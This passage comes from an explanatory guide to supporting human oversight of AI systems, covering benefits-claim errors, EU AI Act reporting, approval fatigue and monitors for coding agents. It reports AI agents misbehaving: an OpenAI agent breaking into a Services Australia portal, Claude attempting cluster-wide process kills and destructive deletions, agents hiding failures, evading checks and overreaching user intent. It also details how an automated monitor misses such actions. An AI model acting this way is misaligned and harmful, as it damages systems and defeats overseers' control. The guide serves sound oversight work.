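The repaired system can then run in the background while staff continue to decide weekly-paid claims by hand. The office receives about 100 of these a day, so three days without an error would suggest an error rate below 1%. If those days fall in a month with four paydays, they can't show whether the repair has fixed the problem behind the original wrong refusals. The analyst should therefore keep the flag open until the repair has worked in a five-payday month too.

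### Reopening past decisions

Repairing the system does not help the people it has already harmed. Suppose the fault had been producing wrong refusals for 60 working days, spread over three months with five paydays each. If the system recommended refusing 40 people paid weekly each day, it made 2,400 such recommendations, of which about 720 were wrong.

How many of those people lost their benefit depends on how many errors the reviewers caught. If they caught half, they overrode 360 refusals and let 2,040 stand, including 360 wrong ones. The records show which refusals were overridden but not which of the others were wrong, so the office has to recheck every refusal that stood. If reviewers caught none of the errors, the office has to recheck all 2,400.

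Reviewing all 2,400 files at 16 minutes each would take 640 hours, or 133 days of one reviewer's time, and cost about €30,700. A database search can reduce this, because the wrongly refused claimants with steady pay are those whose five payments came to between €1,400 and about €1,615. Reviewers could open those 720 or so files, plus a random 300 of the other 1,680 to check whether the search had missed anyone. That would take 57 days of one reviewer's time and cost about €13,000. If the 300 files contained no payday errors, the error rate among the remaining 1,380 would probably be below 1%, which could still leave up to 14 people wrongly refused. The office could open those 1,380 files too for another €17,700, or at least tell the claimants how to ask for a recheck.

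The search needs old records, which may no longer exist. A period containing three five-payday months usually spans six or seven calendar months. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An office that keeps them for exactly six months could lose the earliest cases just as it starts looking for them. It should stop deleting the relevant logs on the day it receives the flag, as far as data protection law allows.

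Where the law permits, the office should correct these decisions without waiting for appeals. Most claimants have no way of knowing that the system added up five paydays, and many will have missed the deadline to appeal. The office should start with people who are still without the benefit, and it should not make anyone apply again. The letter to each claimant should explain the mistake, say how much the office owes and give a contact for anyone who fell behind on rent because of the refusal.

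The wrong approvals are harder to deal with. Six a day over 60 working days in four-payday months would add up to 360. National law determines whether the office can or must recover the money, and the claimants did nothing wrong. The office should not demand repayment based on the database search alone. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts as if people earned their annual income evenly over the year, which gave wrong results for people whose earnings varied. A search based on average pay could produce the same error, so a reviewer has to check the payslips first.

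### Telling the provider and the authorities

If other benefits offices use the same product with the same setting, they probably have the same fault. They may learn of it only if the first office tells the provider.

Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems on the basis of the instructions for use and, where relevant, to inform the provider. If a deployer has reason to think that a system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that enforces the Act) without undue delay.

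The Act does not specify whether excluding one group counts as suspension. Read literally, the duty to "suspend the use of that system" covers all 1,000 daily claims. The office could argue that only the use for people paid weekly presents a risk, and that a complete stop would delay hundreds of valid claims a day. This reading seems sensible, but no court has confirmed it, so the office should explain its reasons in its notice to the authority. The European Union's Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026, added a requirement that the Commission write guidelines on Article 26 but set no deadline.

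As Standard Intelligence summarises it, Article 72 requires providers to systematically collect, document and analyse data about a high-risk system throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers. A provider that received override counts from ten offices could tell whether the payday fault came from its product or from one contractor's setting. The Omnibus replaced a planned mandatory template for the provider's monitoring plan with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Until then, the office can write its own requirements into the contract, such as a reply to every reported pattern within two working days and a warning whenever another customer finds a fault.

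### Which errors count as serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives the time limits as 15 days in general, 10 days where someone may have died and two days for a widespread infringement. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In its draft guidance, the Commission expects the deployer to take over reporting if the provider does not answer within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. The authority then has seven days to act.

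The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists these consequences as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as incidents or malfunctions, but they are serious incidents only if they lead to one of these harms.

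The duty to report may still apply when a person makes the final decision. The draft treats harm as indirectly caused by AI when a lender refuses a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly marked the applicant as unreliable. The situation looks very similar when a reviewer signs off on an AI system's wrong refusal of benefits.

For fundamental rights, the draft sets a higher bar. An infringement must interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). Minor or one-off infringements fall below it. Many recurring errors would therefore not be reportable under Article 73:

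| Error | Serious incident? | What the office should still do |
|---|---|---|
| Payday refusals that reviewers always override | Probably not, because nobody loses the benefit | Inform the provider, and consider whether the system presents a risk |
| Hundreds of wrong refusals that reached claimants | Arguably | Inform the provider and the authority immediately |
| One refusal based on a misread payslip | No | Correct it and record the reason |
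| Wrong approvals that cost the office money | Probably not | Inform the provider |
| A morning when the system is offline | Not unless it causes one of the listed harms | Record it, and tell the provider if it recurs |

The second row is only arguable, because national law sets most benefit rules and the definition refers to obligations under EU law. The office's best argument for reporting is probably the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate and restricts decisions that no human genuinely reviewed. The first row shows a weakness in the scheme, because the better the reviewers are, the less likely a fault is to qualify as a serious incident, even though the same fault may be doing damage at another office with weaker reviewers.

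The starting date of Article 73 is also unclear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says the duty starts on the same dates as the deployers' duties, which for benefits systems means December 2027. The central bank's reading seems better. The Omnibus did not expressly move Articles 72 and 73, but it postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and without those rules the two articles have nothing to apply to.

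The Commission published its draft guidance in September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, updated after the Omnibus appeared in July 2026, noted that the final guidance was still unpublished. Under the Omnibus, some providers will report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. These include most companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model.

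### Known faults that never reached the people affected

The UK's Post Office Horizon scandal, though it did not involve AI, is a clear example of an organisation handling complaints one at a time while its supplier knew of faults. Post Office branches began using Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in 1999. When the cash in a branch fell short of Horizon's figure, the Post Office generally demanded the difference from the subpostmaster who ran the branch. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with Horizon's figures.

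Fujitsu's support staff kept a log of known errors in Horizon, but subpostmasters could not see it. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else had the problem. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called 91 times about unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office sued him, and he went bankrupt. In 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had affected dozens of branches. A note from that time contained a warning that publicity could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. The High Court found in 2019 that bugs had caused discrepancies in branch accounts, and Parliament quashed convictions in bulk in 2024.

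Fujitsu found and repaired some of these faults, so a better repair process would not have been enough. Nobody reliably took each known fault, searched for every branch it could have affected and reopened the debts and prosecutions. The Post Office also had a reason not to look, since it was collecting the money and bringing many of the prosecutions itself. A benefits office has a milder conflict because reopening refusals costs it money from its own budget, which is a good reason to have the internal auditor check how many past decisions the head of claims reopened.

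### A report that took 83 days to arrive

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
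| 19 June | The agent, which had been asked to research medical spending, breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident after reviewing past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia sees the email in a daily sweep, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
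| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records or personal information. But the agent did retrieve non-public data, and the agency could not fix a vulnerability it did not know about. The prime minister said the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

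Most of the delay came before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident, which is partly understandable because its review covered billions of runs. The further 29 days it took to tell the agency are harder to explain. The email then waited in an inbox for a day and a half, even though the agency has a security team that works around the clock. A benefits office and its provider can avoid this last delay by exchanging the names and telephone numbers of the people who handle urgent faults. Services Australia had no such arrangement because it had not bought or authorised the agent.

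### Reports that led to action, and replies that keep reports coming

Staff reports can lead to quick action. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused an AI tool that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after nurses complained of too many alerts. Wong and colleagues later counted the tool's alerts at 24 US hospitals around the start of the Covid-19 pandemic and found that daily alerts had risen by 43% while the number of patients had fallen by 35%. The nurses had noticed a real change, and the hospital acted before anyone had fully explained it. The pause spared staff the excess alerts but did not correct the tool. Too many alerts are also easier to notice than a gradual loss of accuracy, so this case does not show that staff will reliably detect other kinds of failure.

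People are less willing to report problems if they never hear what happened. Evans and colleagues surveyed 773 doctors and nurses in South Australia for a 2006 paper on incident reporting. The barrier they named most often was lack of feedback, cited by 58% of doctors and 62% of nurses. These figures reflect what staff say discourages them, and the survey didn't measure how many reports went unwritten. The same group later tried a package of better feedback, training and simpler forms, and reporting rose. The trial could not separate the effect of feedback from that of the other changes, but a reply takes so little effort that an office need not wait for better evidence.

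NASA's aviation scheme returns a dated slip to each person who reports, and it publishes lessons in a monthly newsletter. The benefits office can be more specific because it knows who sent each flag. The analyst could confirm to the reviewer who suspected the warehouse's payroll that the income figures were too high because of the fifth payday, and say that from that day staff would work out by hand the claims of people paid weekly. A second message would follow when the repair was ready, and a third when the office had paid the arrears.

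Reviewers should also get a reply when a flag leads to no further action. If the analyst checked 40 similar claims and found no more errors than usual, the analyst should tell the reviewer and invite them to write again if the error keeps happening. At five minutes per reply, answering 20 flags a week would take the analyst less than two hours.

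## How to support people who supervise AI agents

The contractor who has to repair the benefits office's income calculation may well give the job to an AI agent. The agent reads the code, rewrites the calculation, tests it on old claims and installs the new version, while one of the contractor's engineers supervises.

Supervising an AI agent is harder than reviewing refusals. A refusal is a single recommendation, and it takes effect only after the reviewer has decided. An agent takes hundreds of steps and may ask for permission at many of them. Most steps take seconds, so either the agent waits for the engineer or the engineer falls behind. Some steps are also hard to undo. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a session in which an automated check stopped Claude, the company's AI model, when it tried to end processes across about 2,000 parts of a computing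 cluster. Claude had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips.

The engineer often has to rely on the agent's own account of its work. Unlike payslips, which come from an employer, a message that all tests have passed comes from the system the engineer is supervising. Agents sometimes hide failures or get around the checks on them, and they can also be wrong about what they have done. Fortune (2026) describes Amazon research which found that the longer an agent reasons without checking the real state of a system, the further its assumptions drift from that state.

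*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) divides the supervisor's work into steering an agent, monitoring it in real time and auditing its work afterwards. A product that offers only a button to approve or refuse supports little of this.

### How much supervision agents take, and how well people do it

Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and it calls human attention the bottleneck. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports from the same study that waiting for a person took up 80% of the elapsed time in agent sessions. The share of sessions that employees devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, though this does not mean that staff spend 22% of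 their day supervising.

In some departments, staff could not supervise agents by reading everything they write. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports estimates that reading a week of their agents' output would take each person 12 hours in marketing, 43 hours in finance, and 424 hours in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of requests to take a single action but reject 39% of its plans. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They also ran an automated check on the same commands.

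| Who blocked the dangerous command | Commands | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The tester | 143 | 13.6% |
| The automated check | 937 | 89.0% |
| At least one of them | 943 | 89.6% |

The last row follows from the published finding that testers blocked only six commands the check had allowed. A person clicking through requests therefore added almost nothing to a working automated check. Testers also showed approval fatigue, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

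The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose company's data is at risk. Those who reached 50 requests may also have clicked fastest from the start. And Anthropic sells the product that did well. But the gap is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

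### Why current agents may make supervision worse

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires, and that current products contribute to this. Agents can take so many sequences of actions that no developer can test them all beforehand. Reading only the final output misses many errors, so someone has to watch the work as it happens, usually the user, who also has a task to finish.

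The user has to follow the agent's reasoning, plans, tool use and results, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. Because most decisions are routine, the user starts judging them quickly, out of habit. The user also does less of the underlying work and gets worse at spotting errors in it. A developer may then treat approvals as a sign of success and train the next version on them. Approvals from tired people would then train the system to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking.

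The link between frequent requests and quick habits has the best support, including the falling catch rate in Anthropic's experiment. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence that skills fade comes mostly from other uses of AI. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, which is a very different task from supervising an agent. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop only as a possibility.

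Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic reads this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That may be right, but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also cannot measure how many dangerous actions nobody interrupted.

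Mitchell and colleagues group their remedies into six kinds. They collected the remedies mainly from research on other automated systems and did not test them on agents, so the evidence in the table is mostly indirect.

| Remedy | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The supervisor records a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation | Mixed: it went with less overreliance in the alien experiment but did not help physicians classify heart sounds |
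| Better-designed decisions | The agent finishes a unit of work, then asks about all of it | Users reject plans far more often than single actions |
| Monitoring of the supervisor | The organisation checks whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant | Research on hospital alerts; two of the proposed measures are new |
| Training and practice | The supervisor regularly does the task without AI | Bainbridge's point that unused skills fade; how much practice is enough is unclear |
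| Breaks, rotation and shifts | Two people share a long-running job | Testers' catch rate fell in long sessions; the experiment did not test breaks |
| Suitable roles | The supervisor gains nothing from approving | Robodebt, where targets discouraged careful review |

Monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could misuse the data to rate staff. An organisation that monitors supervisors should use the results to decide when they need a break or fewer agents to oversee.

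Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. To those who expect better-aligned AI to make supervision unnecessary, they reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that laws already require oversight. They partly agree with those who expect better tools to solve the problem, but say that no interface can cure the fatigue of a long session. This reply is less convincing if the better tool is an automated check that leaves the person with only a few decisions, though someone still has to write the check's rules and deal with what it misses.

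### Amazon's case against repeated approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, says from experience that people who have to approve agents' actions repeatedly start well, then do an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (The Register, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*). He would reserve human approval for cases that absolutely need it and avoid using it at high speed.

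According to an article in The Next Web on Brandwine's views, Amazon instead gives every agent its own identity, so the logs show that an agent acted on behalf of a named employee. That employee remains responsible for what the agent does. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and further limits depend on the task.

Holding the employee responsible is fair only if they can set those limits and see the logs. Someone who can do neither lacks the power and knowledge that responsibility requires under the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues.

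Anthropic also opposes rules that would require approval of every action, according to The Decoder. Both companies sell agents and benefit when customers let the agents run. But Amazon added senior-engineer reviews of AI-assisted changes after an incident in which it lost orders, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. This fits Brandwine's view if the engineers carefully examine a few finished changes instead of approving hundreds of single steps.

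### Choosing which actions a person sees

The contractor can start by sorting actions by how much harm they could do and how easy they are to undo. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. The first is reading and searching, which go ahead without a check. The second is changing files inside the project, which also needs no check because earlier versions remain available. An automated check covers the third tier, which is everything else, such as running commands, fetching web pages or changing files elsewhere.

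Sorting weakens protection against steps that are harmless alone but harmful together. The agent's new income calculation is easy to undo while it sits in the project folder. Once installed, it affects 1,000 claims a day, so the contractor has to treat installation as a separate and riskier action.

A short list of actions should always go to a person, whatever the agent or an automated check makes of them. For the contractor, it might be:

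- deleting data, or overwriting the record of earlier versions
- sending information outside the organisation
- changing permissions, passwords or logging
- installing anything on a live system
- writing to claimants or spending money.

Irreversible actions are rare. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, although Claude classified the actions and software work dominated the sample. The list doesn't protect against dangers nobody thought of. If the contractor adds an entry after every scare, the list will also eventually produce so many requests that supervisors stop reading them.

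For the remaining actions, the agent can ask less often, for example once when it presents its plan. People seem to engage with plans, since they reject 39% of them, though some of those rejections may just be a matter of taste. But a supervisor who reviews only the plan loses the chance to stop a mistake midway, and may wrongly assume that the agent is keeping to the plan. Organisations should save time by reviewing fewer low-risk actions, but some seem to be cutting reviews of high-risk ones. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reports a survey by the software vendor JumpCloud in which the share of organisations requiring a person to review high-risk actions beforehand fell from 40% to 25% in six months. JumpCloud has a commercial interest in the problem, so the exact figures need some caution.

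Agents can also send requests in batches. Ten changes to one database are easier to understand together than as ten separate questions, and the supervisor loses less time switching between tasks. But the supervisor can miss one bad change among many good ones. Someone who spends six minutes on a batch of 60 changes has six seconds for each. The agent must also either wait until the batch is complete or act before anyone has reviewed it, and acting before review is suitable only for reversible actions.

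Sampling means checking some of the actions that went ahead without approval. If the supervisor checks a random share *s* of all actions, and *k* of them are bad, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If a supervisor reviews a random 10% of an agent's actions, an error that occurs 12 times a day has a 72% chance of appearing in the sample on the first day and is almost certain to appear within a week. A single disastrous deletion has a 90% chance of being missed, and even if the supervisor finds it, the data is already gone. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect recurring errors, but actions that could cause rare disasters belong on the list of those that always need approval.

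### A second system as the first check

An automated check can examine every action without getting tired. In Anthropic's coding agent, a fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower model then rechecks only the actions the filter flags. On 10,000 real actions by the company's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while both stages together blocked 0.4%.

The second stage makes the check somewhat less safe. Anthropic also tried the check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The filter alone missed 6.6% of these, and the full check missed 17%. With only 52 cases, the full check's true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. These cases may be harder to recognise than the clearly dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers.

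In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change to a program has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history of changes. Supervisors can reduce such mistakes by saying in the original instruction what the agent may not do.

The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so the agent could not talk the check into a bad decision, and found that the check was worse at catching overreach when it received both the explanations and the results of the agent's actions. An agent's explanations can also persuade a person to make a bad decision, so supervisors should look at the action before they read the agent's reasons for it.

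If the check refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and escalates to the user. This limit helps when an agent keeps trying something it shouldn't, but not when the check approves a dangerous action the first time. Anthropic says the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. The law can also prohibit using a second AI system to help reviewers. In Colorado, AI may not assist in the human reviews that people can request.

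### An approval budget for one supervisor

Suppose the contractor's engineer supervises eight agents, which together take 2,000 actions a day. Under the staffing formula used for the reviewers, the engineer has 288 minutes a day for supervision. If every action needed approval, the engineer would have less than nine seconds for each.

Of the 2,000 actions, 1,700 are searches, or edits that the engineer can easily undo. Another 20 are on the list that always needs approval. An automated check examines the remaining 280, of which six go beyond what the engineer asked for. At Anthropic's error rates, it stops about five of the six and one harmless action. The engineer could then spend the day like this:

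| Work | Number a day | Minutes each | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans, before each agent starts | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Actions that always need approval | 20 | 6 | 120 |
| Actions the automated check stopped | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Random sample of actions the check allowed | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Shared log of agents' misbehaviour | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Unplanned problems | | | 24 |
| Total | | | 288 |

The engineer now makes 64 judgements a day instead of 2,000, and has several minutes for the important ones. However, about one overreaching action a day gets past the check. The sample covers 30 of the 274 allowed actions, so the engineer finds roughly one of these every nine working days, after it has taken effect. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the actions in this group can do. Any action that could wipe out the claims database belongs on the list.

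A manager who assigns more agents because the engineer makes so few decisions could overload the engineer. With 12 agents, the plans, listed actions and stopped actions would take 276 minutes and the log another 20. That exceeds the budget even if the engineer skips the sample and leaves no time for problems. In practice, the engineer would probably drop the sample first, because nobody waits for its results.

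The contractor can reduce the number of actions a supervisor must approve by giving agents fewer permissions. An agent that works on a copy of the claims database cannot delete the real one, so nobody needs to approve its deletions. In its security blog, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends placing such limits outside the agent, in software that applies them the same way every time. These limits take time to set up and sometimes block useful work, but they don't use up the supervisor's attention.

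### What the supervisor needs to see and do

A request for approval should let the supervisor judge the action without reading the whole session. Suppose the agent has finished version 4.3, which goes by the latest weekly payslip. The agent reports that all tests passed and asks to install the new version. The request could look like this:

| Part of the request | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Action** | Replace version 4.2 with version 4.3 on the live system (exact command attached) |
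| **What it affects** | All new claims, about 1,000 a day |
| **Can someone undo it?** | Yes, in ten minutes, but not for decisions already sent |
| **What the engineer asked for** | "Fix the calculation for weekly pay." The instruction did not mention installing it. |
| **Independent test** | 19 of 20 invented claims correct. It refused someone who worked overtime last week. |
| **Urgency** | Can wait until tomorrow |

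The independent test is the most useful entry here. The agent's report may be accurate about the tests it ran, but none of them included overtime. The contractor should keep the 20 invented claims where the agent can't change them, and have a separate program run them and enter the results here. Other independent sources include the database log and an automatic comparison of files before and after the agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking agents' summaries against the raw record of their actions, which an auditor could do for a few sessions each week.

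The urgency of agents' requests is easy to overlook. An Anthropic engineer quoted by Hochstein compared agents to children who ask for help with a juice box "with the same level of concern" as a child with a bleeding finger. A supervisor of eight agents needs a queue that puts a stalled repair to a live system above a question about formatting. The contractor should set the rules for that order, because each agent has no information about the other seven's requests.

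The supervisor also needs a pause button that works without the agent's cooperation. It should block new actions at once and either finish or reverse the one in progress, so that a database isn't left half changed. The same software can hold an agent while it waits for approval. In one arrangement that AWS documents, the workflow stops, a separate application shows the decision to a reviewer, and work resumes only when that application returns an answer. If nobody answers, the action should not go ahead.

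Some questions have to be answered by an engineer who knows how the agents work, such as which passwords an agent can reach or whether a pause will damage a running job. The contractor should give supervisors that engineer's name and telephone number, and a deputy's if the agents run overnight. When a supervisor refuses an action, it helps to tell the agent why. Brandwine says that Amazon got dramatically better results when it explained the harm an action would do to live systems than when it told the agent it lacked permission.

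Finally, supervisors should record refused and regretted actions in a shared log. Otherwise, one supervisor may correct an agent for deleting files it judged to be in the way, and another may have the same trouble the next day. Anthropic keeps a log of this kind, with entries that include deleted branches of code, an exposed login token and attempted changes to a live database. The company used such cases to decide what its automated check should block. It tested the check on 52 cases from sessions where an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it later. A contractor could likewise use its log to decide which actions to add to the list, and which to remove because nobody has ever refused them.

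### Time for safety testers before a release

Safety testers at AI companies supervise agents before customers can use them. They give a new model dangerous or tempting tasks, read the records of what it did and advise on whether it is safe to release. They face the same shortage of attention and also have to meet a launch date.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, down from several months previously. One person who had tested GPT-4, an earlier model, told the paper that testers had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had sped up the work. The same month, METR said it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and expected more effort to reveal higher performance.

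OpenAI's answer is reasonable for tests that a computer can score, but less convincing for problems that somebody has to notice in a long record of an agent's work. Suppose a test produces 2,000 records that take ten minutes each to read. Six testers who each have 288 minutes a day would need 12 working days to read them all. If the launch is in five days, they can read 864, fewer than half. An automated check could choose which ones they read, but they would then miss problems in the records it wrongly passed over.

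The available information for 2026 covers outside testers' access more than the number of days they get. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how, between March and June, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and received non-public information about how the companies used them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Embedded evaluators can start before a release is imminent, which should relieve some of the time pressure, but the plan would not by itself let them delay a launch.

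Companies can find time when they are worried enough. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents with its agents, and that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Testers would benefit if companies set time aside before anything goes wrong. A company could base the length of the testing period on the number of records its testers need to read, publish that length, and restart the period for the affected tests if the model changes. The head of testing should be able to extend the period without permission from whoever set the launch date.

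## How to test whether reviewers have enough support

The benefits office's plan now provides for 17 reviewers on duty, a one-page sheet describing the system, named people who answer questions and a form for reporting recurring errors. But four of the posts may be vacant, the sheet may describe an old version of the system, and the analyst named on the form may have left. Managers can easily miss these gaps because the recorded decisions look much the same with or without them.

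Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An office can't measure this directly, because it doesn't know which errors its reviewers missed. But it can check whether each kind of support works when someone tries to use it, and estimate how many errors reviewers miss by giving them cases with known answers.

### An audit in six steps

The auditor should be someone who does not manage the reviewers. Reading the paperwork first gives the auditor claims to check, and interviewing the reviewers last lets them explain any claims that did not match what the auditor found.

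The auditor first checks whether the staffing plan's 12 minutes per refusal came from timing careful reviews or from the computer's logs. The auditor then picks ten past dates and counts the reviewers who were at work. If the plan assumed 17 reviewers and only 13 were there, reviewers had 9.4 minutes for each refusal. The auditor also checks for any daily target for closed files, including an unwritten one.

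Next, the auditor watches some reviews, for instance five by each of six reviewers, and notes which documents the reviewers open. People work more carefully when watched, so the auditor also needs the previous month's log of opened documents. If reviewers opened the payslips in all 30 watched reviews but in only 55% of last month's, they know they should open them and probably lack the time. If they didn't open them even when watched, they may not know that they should.

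The auditor then checks the documents on a reviewer's computer, using a reviewer's login, because a link that works for a manager may not work for a reviewer. The version number on the sheet should match the one on the screen. It also helps to time how long a reviewer takes to find the warning about five-payday months.

To test escalation, the auditor asks a reviewer to send a realistic question through the normal route, such as how the income rule treats a yearly bonus. The auditor records when a usable answer arrives, whether it is right and whether other reviewers hear about it. At least one test should run while the named recipient is on leave. Testing a request to halt the system needs more care. The manager should know it is a drill, so that the telephone call and the decision are real but nobody stops the system.

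The auditor chooses a pattern flag that is at least six months old. Managers shouldn't choose it, since they would naturally offer a success. The auditor asks for evidence that someone protected new claimants, repaired the fault, reopened past decisions and replied to the reviewer, because "closed" may mean only that the analyst forwarded the flag to the contractor.

Finally, the auditor interviews reviewers one at a time, without their managers, and promises not to attribute what they say. Questions about events, such as "When did you last want to ask for help and decide not to?", work better than questions about opinions, such as "Do you feel supported?" Interviews can reveal pressures that the logs don't record, such as a team leader who sighs at every override. They are much less useful for finding out whether the AI has got worse. In the heart-sound trial, only one in eight physicians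 mentioned that it had without being asked.

### Five measures and how they mislead

Between audits, the office can follow a few figures that its software probably collects already.

| Measure | What it shows | How it misleads | What to read with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Whether reviewers could have read the file | A file can be open while nobody reads it, and an average hides rushed work on hard cases | Times for each kind of case, and which documents reviewers opened |
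| Override rate | How often reviewers reject the recommendation | It rises when the AI gets worse and also when reviewers make more mistakes | A blind recheck of some overrides and some confirmations |
| Agreement between reviewers | Whether they apply the rules alike | Two people who confirm everything agree perfectly | How many overrides they have in common |
| Escalation response time | How quickly someone replies | An automatic acknowledgement may count as a reply, and people who have given up asking do not appear | The number of escalations, and the time to a usable answer |
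| Share of flags closed | Whether someone processes the flags | An analyst can close a flag without repairing anything | The error rate in the affected group afterwards |

Agreement between reviewers looks better than it is whenever errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers check the same 400 refusals and each overrides 20. If they agree on 92% of the refusals, they disagree on 32 and have only four overrides in common. If both had chosen their 20 at random, they would have shared one on average.

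Reviewers may override an AI often because they trust it too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. A hospital with such radiologists could report many overrides and still make worse decisions than it should. To check whether overrides are justified, a hospital can use a blind recheck, in which an experienced colleague decides, say, 50 overridden and 50 confirmed cases again without knowing which are which.

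### What 95% agreement says about VioGén

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to assess the risk to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. A police officer records which of 35 risk indicators are present, and the system calculates one of five risk levels, which determines how much police protection the woman receives. Police were sceptical at first, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). But Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reported that officers kept the calculated level in 95% of cases, and concluded that VioGén was in practice an automated system with minimal human oversight.

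Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, describes the case of Lobna Hemid, who was killed in 2022 after VioGén had rated her risk as low. She also cites New York Times figures showing that 55 of 247 women killed after a police assessment (22%) had been rated at low or negligible risk. About 87% of active cases in 2021 had one of those two ratings, so the ratings seem to have carried some information, but a low rating was far from a guarantee of safety.

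The 95% figure still can't show whether officers were thinking about the cases. In the benefits office, where 20 of the day's 400 refusals are wrong, three very different teams would all agree with the system 95% of the time:

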